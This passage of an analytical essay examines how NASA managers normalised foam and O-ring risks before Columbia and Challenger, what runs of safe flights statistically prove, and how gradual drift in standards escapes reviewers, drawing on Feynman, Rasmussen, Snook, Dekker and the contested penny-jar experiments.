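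Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. The point about the bottom layer was reasonable, but nobody knew whether Crater would still overestimate the damage from debris so far outside the range of the tests.

The front edge of the wing was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. For these panels, the team used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel, at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that because foam was less dense than ice, a panel would survive a strike at up to 21 degrees, the same angle as in that scenario.

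At 7 a.m. on January 24, contractors presented the findings to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside the range of its data. They concluded that the analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

An hour later McCormack summarized this for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace, and McCormack agreed. They were now treating the analysis's failure to show danger as a finding that there was none. The official minutes left out the discussion, so a senior official who relied on them would not have learned that there was a question.

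### What foam could do

On July 7, 2003, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at one of the carbon panels at 777 feet per second. The block carried more than 15,000 foot-pounds of energy, over two million times what the specification had required the heat shield to withstand. As Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, the block punched a hole about 16 inches square, and Board member Scott Hubbard said the test had established the "direct cause" of the accident.

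Spaceflight Now reported that in earlier tests, foam of similar weight did only minimal damage to tiles when it struck at shallow angles. Schomburg may therefore have been right about the tiles, but he was not an expert on the carbon panels, and the managers who relied on him did not ask about the difference. Foam had been breaking off the ramp for two decades, but NASA had never tested what it would do to a panel.

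### History as a cause

"History As Cause", the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's comparison of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, argued that earlier decisions about foam had set precedents that shaped what managers and engineers did in January 2003. The budget also mattered, since the shuttle program had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade.

Emails from the flight show that precedent carried weight even with a manager who thought the reasoning behind it was poor. On January 21 another manager reminded Rocha how October's readiness review had dealt with foam. That same morning, Ham asked what argument NASA had used to keep flying after earlier foam losses. After reading it, she wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review, and neither had challenged the argument there. Even as Ham criticized it, her main concern was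 whether it would justify the next launch.

After the 1986 *Challenger* accident, NASA moved control of the shuttle program to headquarters and created a safety office there, though the office lacked the direct authority the *Challenger* commission had recommended. NASA also stopped describing the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is. But the Board found that managers had undone many of the reforms, that schedule pressure had returned, and that the safety offices were again too weak to intervene. The surviving reforms also made people more confident that the system was safe.

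NASA introduced the in-family label as one of its reforms after *Challenger*. The label was meant to separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones so that the unfamiliar ones would get more attention. As a result, familiar problems got less attention, and foam strikes were among the most familiar.

Vaughan wrote this chapter, so the Board's agreement with her theory does not independently confirm it, and the parallel has to be judged on the details.

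### How far the parallel holds

The Challenger and Columbia accidents do match in several details. O-ring damage and foam loss both violated the shuttle's design, and accepting each one the first time set a precedent. Each accident followed an unusually clear warning that had done no serious harm, the cold launch of January 1985 for Challenger and the foam strike of October 2002 for Columbia. In both cases, worried engineers had to prove that there was a danger.

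But the chapter also says that NASA accepted "worsening anomalies" in both cases, and for foam this is doubtful. The longest pieces known to have come off the ramp before *Columbia*'s last flight did so between 1983 and 1992, and elsewhere in its report the Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that foam loss stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's lifetime. O-ring damage got worse and NASA raised its limits accordingly, whereas foam loss stayed about as bad while the labels for it became milder. An overseer looking for worsening foam loss might have found none. To see the problem, she would have had to compare the labels over time or go back to the specification.

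She would also have had less to read. The Board found no paper trail for foam like the one the O-ring engineers had left, and NASA had not adequately analyzed the trend.

The argument during *Columbia*'s flight began after liftoff and was about whether to take pictures of the shuttle. It went on for two weeks in emails and meetings at several NASA centers, whereas the dispute on the eve of *Challenger*'s launch was over in one evening. Some of the *Columbia* managers' conduct also fits poorly with Vaughan's picture of people following the rules. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day, but it met only five times in the 16-day flight.

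The engineers also ended up endorsing the official conclusion. On January 26 Rocha reported that the last part of the analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue. The next day a manager asked him and several other engineers in Houston whether they agreed, and they all did, though they knew that most of their colleagues still wanted pictures. Before *Challenger*, a poll of Thiokol's engineers would have revealed their opposition, but this small poll produced unanimous reassurance. The manager would have learned more by asking whether the engineers had the evidence they needed.

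### Starliner

NASA has recently both repeated the pattern and, to some extent, resisted it. In June 2024 the agency launched two astronauts to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which temporarily lost the ability to maneuver as it approached. In an investigation published in February 2026, NASA blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware, and admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. The management scholar Roberto (2026), who had studied an earlier failed mission, highlighted a passage about a "posture of risk acceptance" among NASA and Boeing leaders. But after reviewing flight data and testing on the ground, NASA brought the capsule home empty in September 2024 and returned the astronauts on a SpaceX craft the following March. It has also declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although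 nobody was hurt. NASA treated foam strikes in the opposite way, but the Starliner declaration came 20 months after the launch, and the administrator who announced it, Jared Isaacman, was judging decisions made under his predecessor. In a letter quoted by The Space Review, he wrote that the risks "were not fully understood at the time".

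## How much a run of safe outcomes proves

Before both accidents, managers argued that a known problem was tolerable because shuttles had flown with it and returned safely. By January 1986 the shuttle had made 24 flights without losing a crew. That record was evidence of safety, but simple arithmetic shows that it was weak evidence.

### What 24 safe flights rule out

Suppose every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster. The chance that one flight is safe is then 1 − p. The chance that two in a row are safe is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for 24 in a row it is (1 − p)^24. So a shuttle that lost its crew on one flight in 20, on average, would still have had a 0.95^24, or 29%, chance of completing all 24 flights safely.

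The higher p is, the less likely a perfect record becomes. Statisticians often look for the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)^24 = 0.05
- 1 − p = 0.05^(1/24) = 0.883
- p = 0.117, or about 12%

Statisticians call this figure of about 12% the 95% upper bound. If the risk had been any higher, a run of 24 safe flights would have had less than a one in 20 chance of happening. This doesn't mean that the risk was probably close to 12%. The flights gave reasonable grounds to reject a risk of one in five, but not one in ten.

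After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure, p, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. The approximation works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np must be about 3 at the bound. For 24 flights, it gives 12.5%. To show from flights alone that the risk was below 1 in 100, NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss.

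### The engineers' figure and the managers' figure

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

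The flights could hardly settle this disagreement, because both figures made a perfect record likely.

| Chance of losing a shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 78.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 61.6% |
| 1 in 25 | 37.5% |

The 24 safe flights were only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers' (99.98 divided by 78.6), although the two figures differed by a factor of a thousand.

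How much an overseer should have trusted each figure after the flights also depends on how much she trusted it before. If she had thought the two figures equally likely, the flights should have left her 56% sure of the managers' figure. If she had favored the engineers' figure by ten to one, she should still have favored it by nearly eight to one. Each further safe flight would have shifted the odds toward the managers' figure by about 1%, so starting from even odds, it would have taken around 300 safe flights in a row to favor that figure by 20 to 1. A single loss multiplies the odds in favor of the engineers' figure by about 1,000, because the engineers put the chance of a loss at 1 in 100 and the managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

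The 87 safe missions between *Challenger* and *Columbia* were only slightly better evidence of safety. If each mission had a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, there was still a 42% chance that all 87 would be safe.

The managers did not get their figure by counting failures. Feynman quoted a 1985 NASA study that put the probability of success on a crewed vehicle as "necessarily very close to 1.0", and asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 a fairer figure for a mature rocket. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk to 1 in 25 per flight. NASA objected, with some reason, that the rockets in the count were unmanned. Feynman allowed that careful selection and inspection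 of parts might bring a rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. As the last row of the table shows, even boosters no better than earlier rockets had more than a one in three chance of getting through 24 flights without a failure.

### What NASA counted as a success

The calculations so far assume that the number of successes is correct. Feynman found that for some parts of the shuttle, NASA had changed what it counted as a failure.

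His main example was the turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pumps of the main engines. NASA had originally followed a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine being certified. The FAA treats a cracked blade as a failure. When engineers found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, although twofold safety would have required a limit less than half as long. NASA defended its limit on the grounds that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that, 1,900 seconds, was above the limit. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them.

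NASA could also say that no engine had failed if it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. It could then treat cracks as a maintenance problem, as it later treated foam damage. Feynman conceded that this might be right if cracks always grew slowly enough for an inspection to catch them in time. The evidence was that three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, and no blade had broken. With no failures in three trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is 63%.

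He found the same habit in the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor. The formula that NASA used to predict erosion was no reassurance either, because some of the measurements it was fitted to were twice the predicted value and others were half.

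### The cold flights

The bound of 12% also treats all 24 flights as repetitions of one trial, which was badly wrong for *Challenger*. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F, and the forecast for the joints on the morning of the launch was 31°F. There had been no trials at that temperature, so the upper bound for a launch that cold was 100%.

Although there had been no disasters to study, there had been damage, and it depended on temperature. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights. These are the flights on which it found erosion, leakage of hot gas or heat damage in the field joints:

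| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

All four flights launched below 65°F had damage, compared with 3 of the other 19 (16%). An overseer who saw only the overall rate, 7 flights in 23 or 30%, would have guessed that a cold launch was no more likely to cause damage than any other. If the seven damaged flights had been scattered at random, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. This overstates the case a little, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after seeing which flights had damage.

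The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had compared temperatures only among the seven flights with damage. That comparison could show how severe the damage was at different temperatures, but not how often it occurred. The flight at 53°F had two damaged joints, the flights at 57°F, 58°F and 63°F and the two at 70°F had one each, and the flight at 75°F had two. Because the coldest and warmest of these flights had the most damaged joints, temperature seemed to make no difference. The 16 flights without damage, which the managers left out, were all at 66°F or warmer.

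The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley made this omission famous in their 1989 paper *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. In *Challenger*, a teaching note that reprints their introduction, Cherry asks whether the incomplete graph would have pointed to the right answer anyway if the flight at 75°F had damaged one joint instead of two. It might have, because the seven points would then have shown the most damage at the coldest temperature. The mistake of leaving out the other 16 might then have done no harm.

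It is less certain who made the mistake. Dalal and his colleagues say that a graph of the damaged flights played an important part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch. But Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, says that two Thiokol employees supplied the comparison afterwards to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts the engineers actually faxed were even less informative. *Representation and Misrepresentation* criticizes the design writer Edward Tufte for faulting the engineers' display of their data without being sure of the facts. The engineers were right about the cold. A fairer question is why nobody at Thiokol or NASA had made the comparison in the year since the flight at 53°F.

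### Estimating the risk at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley asked what a statistician could have told NASA that night from the data available. Each flight had six field joints, so 23 flights gave them 138 joints, each either damaged or undamaged. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

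A version of the calculation with every step written out appears in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, which dates from shortly after the accident. For joints leak-tested at 200 pounds per square inch, the fitted formula for erosion of a primary ring is

ln(odds of erosion) = 8.3 − 0.17 × temperature in °F

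At 60°F the right-hand side is −1.9, so the odds are e^(−1.9), or 0.15, and the probability for each joint is 13%. At 31°F the right-hand side is about 3.0, the odds are about 21 to 1, and the probability is 95%.

To destroy a shuttle, hot gas had to erode a joint's primary ring, get past it, erode the secondary ring and then get past that too. In the flight data for field and nozzle joints, gas had got past the primary ring in seven cases, about 29% of those in which the ring had eroded. It had eroded the secondary ring in two of those seven. Multiplying the chances of the first three steps (0.95, 0.29 and 2/7) gives about 8% per joint. There were no data for the last step because no secondary ring had ever failed. If an eroded secondary ring fails a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one of the six joints fails is about 11%. If it fails half the time, which is roughly what Boisjoly's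 "jump ball" implied, the chance is about 22%.

Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. Waiting would have removed most of the risk, but the remaining 2% was still about twice the engineers' estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle from any cause.

If the risk was 13%, the joints had an 87% chance of holding. Had *Challenger* come back, NASA would have had 25 safe flights, one of them at 31°F, and the next engineer who worried about launching in the cold would have had to explain why 31°F was no longer acceptable.

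The Committee's analysis seems to conflict with the earlier account of the leak test. Once temperature was in the model, test pressure had no statistically significant effect on erosion in the field joints. The Committee found this curious, given the evidence that high pressure blew holes in the putty. But all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the field-joint test pressure to 200 pounds, so the effects of temperature and pressure are hard to separate with these data.

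### Beyond the coldest flight

The 95% figure for erosion comes from extending a curve 22 degrees beyond the range of the data. Later statisticians have mostly agreed that the launch was too dangerous, but have objected to how precise the estimate looked.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, fitted six models to the same data. One assumed that temperature had no effect, and the data were strong evidence against it. The other five gave almost the same answers between 53°F and 81°F, so the flights gave little evidence about which was right. But at 31°F, their average estimates of the chance of erosion ranged from 54% to 97%. Dalal and his colleagues had given a 90% interval of 50% to 100%. Combining the models widened this to between 33% and 100%, which Draper judged to be worth about as much information as observing a single joint at 31°F. His average estimate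 was still 88%, the same as theirs, so accounting for more uncertainty did not make the launch look safer.

The estimate also depends on what counts as damage. Simonoff included joints where gas had leaked past a ring without eroding it, and his formula gives an 82% chance of damage per joint at 31°F. When he left out the flight at 75°F, whose two damaged joints had leakage but no erosion, he got 96%. One warm flight could shift the estimate by 14 points because there were so few flights.

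Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step from 53°F to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" and argue that logistic regression is the wrong tool for it. They instead combine the flight data with experts' judgment of how strongly cold affects the rings. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, points out that no data can settle which model holds beyond the observed range, so he offers different models for pessimistic and optimistic decision makers.

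This lets an overseer see the choice being made, though it may sound like giving up on evidence. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers had better evidence than flight statistics, because Thiokol's own tests showed that a cold O-ring springs back slowly. Anyone who wanted to launch had to be optimistic about how that slow rebound would affect the seal at 31°F.

### Near misses

Recording each flight only as safe or lost can reverse the conclusion the flight supports, because it leaves out damage. Suppose a shuttle joint is either sound or weak. A sound joint comes back damaged from one flight in 100 and never fails, while a weak joint comes back damaged from 29 flights in 100 and destroys the shuttle on one in 100. A flight that returns with a damaged joint therefore favors the weak joint by 29 to 1, but if it is recorded only as safe, it favors the sound joint by 100 to 99.

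Decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have run experiments on how people interpret near misses, with NASA staff among the participants. In one, people assessed the manager of a spacecraft project that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one, though his decisions were no better than those of the manager who failed. In another, people operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on in threatening weather or stop. Those who had heard about earlier near misses were more likely to drive on.

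Some of that is reasonable, because surviving a storm is slight evidence that storms are survivable. People might also take chances with an imaginary rover that they would not take with a crew, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size at a real readiness review. Still, the direction matches Feynman's complaint, and NASA's own staff showed the same effect.

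Later experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and their colleagues found that a near miss can also make people more careful. People tend to accept more risk when they see a near miss as a sign of resilience, because the system coped, and less when they see it as a sign of vulnerability, because disaster almost happened.

Many events can be read as evidence of either resilience or luck. When *Atlantis* lost a tile in 1988, one could say that the shuttle had withstood the damage, or that the aluminum plate behind the tile had saved it. Both statements are true, so it is more useful to ask what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. If a barrier stopped the harm as its designers intended, and with a wide margin, the event is some evidence of resilience. *Atlantis* was lucky that the plate was there. The secondary O-ring that held in April 1985 is a harder case, because it did the job it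 was designed for but lost some of its own material in the process.

A report that a flight met its objectives leaves out how close the flight came to failing. An overseer who receives only outcomes will unknowingly count near misses as successes.

### When success is good evidence

An engineer could fairly object that this standard would ground everything. NASA could not have gathered evidence from 300 flights before the first shuttle launch, and no test stand reproduces a whole flight. People who build new machines have to learn from operating them, and a machine's continued success is some evidence that it is reliable.

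Feynman's figures for the main engines support this. The engines had failed seriously around 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. If the failure rate had not changed, there was only about a 1% chance of so few in the second half. So the engines had very probably improved, and Feynman credited the engineers with apparently solving many of the problems. He still thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, while management's figure was 1 in 100,000.

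The engine record was good evidence because the failures were visible, engineers traced and fixed them, and the engines then ran for a long time under much the same loads. Safe flights are much weaker evidence when the next flight will be colder or heavier, or when an important part has changed.

Safe outcomes also prove little when the hazard was usually absent. In October 2002, the tank project cited 112 flights without "safety of flight" damage from foam. That record gives an upper bound of 2.6%, or one flight in 38, on the chance of such damage per flight, which is not very reassuring. But a flight on which no large piece of foam came off could not show what a large piece would do. There were six known losses of foam from the left bipod ramp before *Columbia*'s last flight. The upper bound for six trials is 39%, and not every piece that came off hit the orbiter.

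*An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* describes a way to avoid depending on flights alone. It starts with physical models of how each part might fail, including their uncertainties, and then uses test and flight results to adjust the estimated probabilities of failure. How much a safe flight changes those estimates depends on the model. The method requires somebody to understand the failure well enough to model it, and nobody at NASA understood the foam that well.

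A success is good evidence that a system is sound only if a faulty system would probably have failed, so a good test can be much stronger evidence than a safe flight. Suppose a test catches a serious fault nine times in ten and never rejects a sound system. A sound system is then ten times as likely to pass as one with the fault. If the same fault would destroy only one flight in 100, a sound system is 1.01 times as likely to fly safely, and it takes about 229 safe flights to match the evidence from passing that one test.

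Feynman found one part of the shuttle program that worked this way. An independent group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would, trying to make the programs fail. The group treated any error found at this stage as very serious and studied its origin, even though no shuttle had been in danger. It had found only about six such errors. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

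## Why gradual decline goes one way and escapes reviewers

Cutting the shuttle's software tests would have saved money in the next budget, but any loss of safety would have stayed hidden until a faulty program flew. Many small decisions share this imbalance, which helps explain why standards slip more easily than they rise.

### The pull toward the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known account of this pull. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company goes broke, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is unsafe.

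No instruction covers every situation, so people inside this space keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower costs and staff try to save effort. These pressures move work away from the first two edges, and so toward the safety boundary.

Even a slight tendency to move toward the safety boundary makes decline very likely over many small changes. Suppose a maintenance crew changes its routine 100 times, and each change takes it one step toward the boundary or one step away. If both directions are equally likely, the crew has a 46% chance of ending up farther from the boundary than it started. If 60% of the changes go toward the boundary, that chance falls to about 2%, and the crew ends up 20 steps closer on average. After only ten changes, though, the crew still has a 17% chance of being farther away, so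 someone who watched for a short time could easily think that safety was improving.

People usually notice when they approach the limits of their budget or workload, because money runs short or staff complain, but they seldom know where the safety limit is. One reason is defense in depth, the practice of guarding against an accident with several safeguards. If someone bypasses one safeguard, the others still hold and nothing visibly happens. How close a worker is to an accident then depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining safeguards.

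Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Operations managers had put crews under time pressure and moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where it needed a different docking procedure. The people who made these decisions were trying to run their own part of the business efficiently, and none of them could see the whole situation.

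Rasmussen also warned against treating broken rules as a sign of danger. People almost never follow instructions exactly, which is why workers can disrupt an organization by "working to rule". After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find a rule that someone broke, but an overseer would find plenty of broken rules in a safe organization too.

Safety campaigns can counter this decline, but in Rasmussen's view only while someone keeps up the pressure. This fits NASA's experience after *Challenger*, where managers later undid many of the reforms.

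He thought of safety management as a control problem, in which somebody measures conditions and corrects them, and wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." An overseer's measuring channel consists largely of the reports she receives. The people who write and check those reports are under the same pressure to save time and effort. The evidence can therefore weaken along with the work it describes, as it did when the school inspector gradually replaced her unannounced visits with a monthly sheet.

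### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, showed that practice can drift without much pressure to cut costs. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines the April 14, 1994 accident in which two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard.

Snook uses the term "practical drift" for the way local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Under the written orders, aircraft had to change their identification code and radio frequency when they entered the no-fly zone. Helicopter crews had long kept the settings they used outside it, and the controllers who tracked them from a radar plane had grown used to this. This caused no trouble because the helicopters and fighters rarely interacted. On the day of the accident, the fighter pilots got no valid reply on the code for the zone,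 and they could not hear the helicopters on the fighters' radio frequency because the helicopters were on a different one. The pilots flew past to identify the helicopters by sight and mistook them for Iraqi aircraft.

Snook's account explains why drift can be harmless for years. While units work separately, each can follow its own version of the rules without trouble. When they suddenly have to work together, each expects the others to follow the written rules. An overseer who knows an organization mainly from its manuals makes the same mistake as the fighter pilots, assuming that people follow the written rules.

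### Drift with approval

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a decline that overseers themselves approve. One of his examples of what he calls "drift into failure" is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. A long threaded rod called a jackscrew moved the horizontal stabilizer on the aircraft's tail. The threads of the nut it turned in had worn away for lack of grease.

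When this family of aircraft was new, mechanics were supposed to grease the jackscrew about every 300 flight hours. By the time of the accident, the airline had extended the interval in stages to about 2,550 hours, with the regulator's acceptance. The regulator would probably have objected to a single request to grease the part an eighth as often. But each extension looked modest compared with the current interval, at which aircraft had been flying safely.

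Dekker considered the regulator part of the drift. Each change an overseer approves becomes the starting point for the next request, and her approval also reassures everyone else.

### What the models leave open

An overseer can't use any of these accounts to predict how fast an organization is drifting or when it will have an accident. Rasmussen's diagram has no units, and it doesn't show where the boundary lies in any particular workplace.

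They also don't predict that the pull toward danger will be stronger than the pull toward safety. Airlines have competed fiercely for decades while their fatal accident rate has fallen, so the pull toward safety must on balance have been stronger there. The three examples are also all disasters, so they show how drift can lead to disaster but not how often it does. Anyone who works backward from an accident will probably find a series of relaxed standards, but might find the same thing at a company that never had an accident.

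Still, the models are a reason for an overseer not to assume that small departures will cancel out over time. If savings are visible and lost safety is not, she should expect most departures to reduce safety.

### Comparing each report with the last

An overseer can see every step of a decline and still miss the overall decline. Suppose a chemical plant has 100 safety valves and reports each quarter how many it tested. The regulator's reviewer compares each report with the previous one and objects if the number has fallen by more than five. The plant reports 100, then 96, then 92, and the number keeps falling by four each quarter. Ten quarters after the first report, the plant is testing only 60 valves, but no single drop has been large enough for her to object.

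The reviewer applied her rule correctly every time, so she need not have been lazy or forgetful to miss the decline. A stricter limit would not help much, because the number also varies for harmless reasons and she would soon be objecting to trivial changes. If she had compared every report with the original 100, she would have objected at 92.

NASA used the same kind of comparison when it closed the 1997 foam problem because damage was back to its recent level.

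Past approvals also make the next objection harder. By the time the plant is testing 64 valves, the reviewer has accepted nine reductions of four valves each. If she rejects the tenth, the plant can fairly ask what is different this time, and the only honest answer may be that she should have objected earlier. Each further approval adds another decision she would have to disown. Linda Ham was in a similar position during *Columbia*'s last flight, since she had let the foam argument she called lousy pass at the October review.

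### People who remember the original standard

A new reviewer would have no past approvals to defend, but she might not know that the plant used to test every valve. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook points out that organizations constantly lose experts and train their replacements, and that complex systems always run with many flaws present. A newcomer therefore learns the job in a system that is already partly broken, and can easily assume its condition is normal.

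In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described this problem among fisheries scientists and called it the "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and measures losses from there.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in a 2005 survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species as the young ones, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Some had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Part of this difference would arise even if everyone had a perfect memory, because older people have had more time to see a species disappear. More tellingly, few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although they could have asked people who had caught them.

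Hospitals may have the same problem, though the evidence here is an expert's argument rather than a measurement. Vincent (2026), in *Is it safe to conduct interventional research*, argues that staff under pressure devise workarounds for faults in the system, and that people come to accept these workarounds as everyday practice even as they accumulate and make harm more likely.

Unlike fishers, who have no written standard for how many grouper the sea should hold, a reviewer usually has a standard, so it matters whether she goes back to it or relies on the last report.

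### The penny-jar experiments

For years, *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) provided the most direct evidence that reviewers overlook gradual decline. Other researchers still cite its experiments, though these no longer deserve much weight.

In the first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the money in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. Everyone saw the same estimates in the last six rounds.

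The gradual estimates passed the 10% limit in round 4, with a step no bigger than the others. Three more experiments varied the design:

| Study | Participants | How approvers were paid | Inflated estimates approved after a gradual rise | Inflated estimates approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of each estimate they approved | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | A share of each estimate they approved | 43% | 12% |
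| 3 | 148, in two groups | A share of each estimate they approved | 56% | 32% |
| | | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

In the first study, approvers could profit slightly by knowingly approving a false estimate. An approver earned 4% of the estimate, or 56 cents on $14. A computer checked one estimate in ten and fined her $5 if she had approved an inflated one, so approving an inflated estimate cost her 50 cents in fines on average. The fourth study removed this incentive. People approved far fewer inflated estimates, but the gap between the gradual and sudden conditions remained.

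In the second study, participants also made their own estimates after 12 rounds of judging other people's. Those who had seen the gradual rise estimated that the jar held $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. The gradual-rise group seemed to have come to believe part of the inflation.

These findings strongly support the idea that reviewers miss a gradual decline only if the data are sound. In 2023 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada reported signs of tampering in the data of four other papers co-written by Francesca Gino. Harvard concluded that she committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the misconduct. Nautilus' *How Tiny Shortcuts Are Poisoning Science* mentions several high-profile retractions involving her work.

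The penny-jar paper was not one of those four, but its co-author Max Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, he stated that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all of the paper's four studies, that he never had the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result.

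The published numbers also contain two oddities. In the first study, only 26% of people who saw the gradual rise approved the estimate in round 11, though it had gone up by the usual 40 cents or so, and 61% approved almost the same figure in the next round. The statistical test for the second study uses 200 judgments, but 74 people judging two rounds each would have made only 148. There may be innocent explanations, such as a photograph that made the jar look unusually empty in the first study and an error in the write-up of the second.

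The 2009 results are not good evidence that people notice gradual inflation less readily than a sudden jump, because a replication failed and there are no data to recheck. That one failure does not prove that people notice both equally readily.

### Slow changes in plain view

Other experiments have tested whether people slide into misconduct themselves. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one by Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students solved math problems for money. Some could earn $2.50 per correct answer in every round. Others could earn nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and for the rest the payment rose gradually from 25 cents. The researchers concluded that gradual increases made it easier for people to justify questionable conduct.

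By contrast, in four bribery experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it. Apparently some people would rather do one bad thing than several. But both groups of researchers were studying temptation, and a reviewer can miss a decline without being tempted.

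Experiments on vision are closer to the reviewer's problem. Psychologists already knew that people often miss a large change in a picture if a blank screen briefly interrupts their view. In 2000 Daniel Simons, Steven Franconeri and Rebecca Reimer removed the interruption and changed part of the picture slowly instead. People often missed this change too. In one experiment they missed more changes when the picture changed gradually than when a blank screen separated the old picture from the new one.

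A reviewer receives reports months apart and can compare any two of them side by side. The people in these experiments, who were watching a screen, could not do this with the pictures. A slow change should therefore be easier for the reviewer to find, provided that she looks at an old report as well as the last one.

### Whether professionals do better

Unlike the students who judged jars for a few dollars, auditors have training, written standards and colleagues who review their work, and they can lose their careers over a bad audit. But they also handle far more material, and a year passes between audits. Expertise does not fully protect against bias, since NASA staff showed the usual bias in the near-miss experiments.

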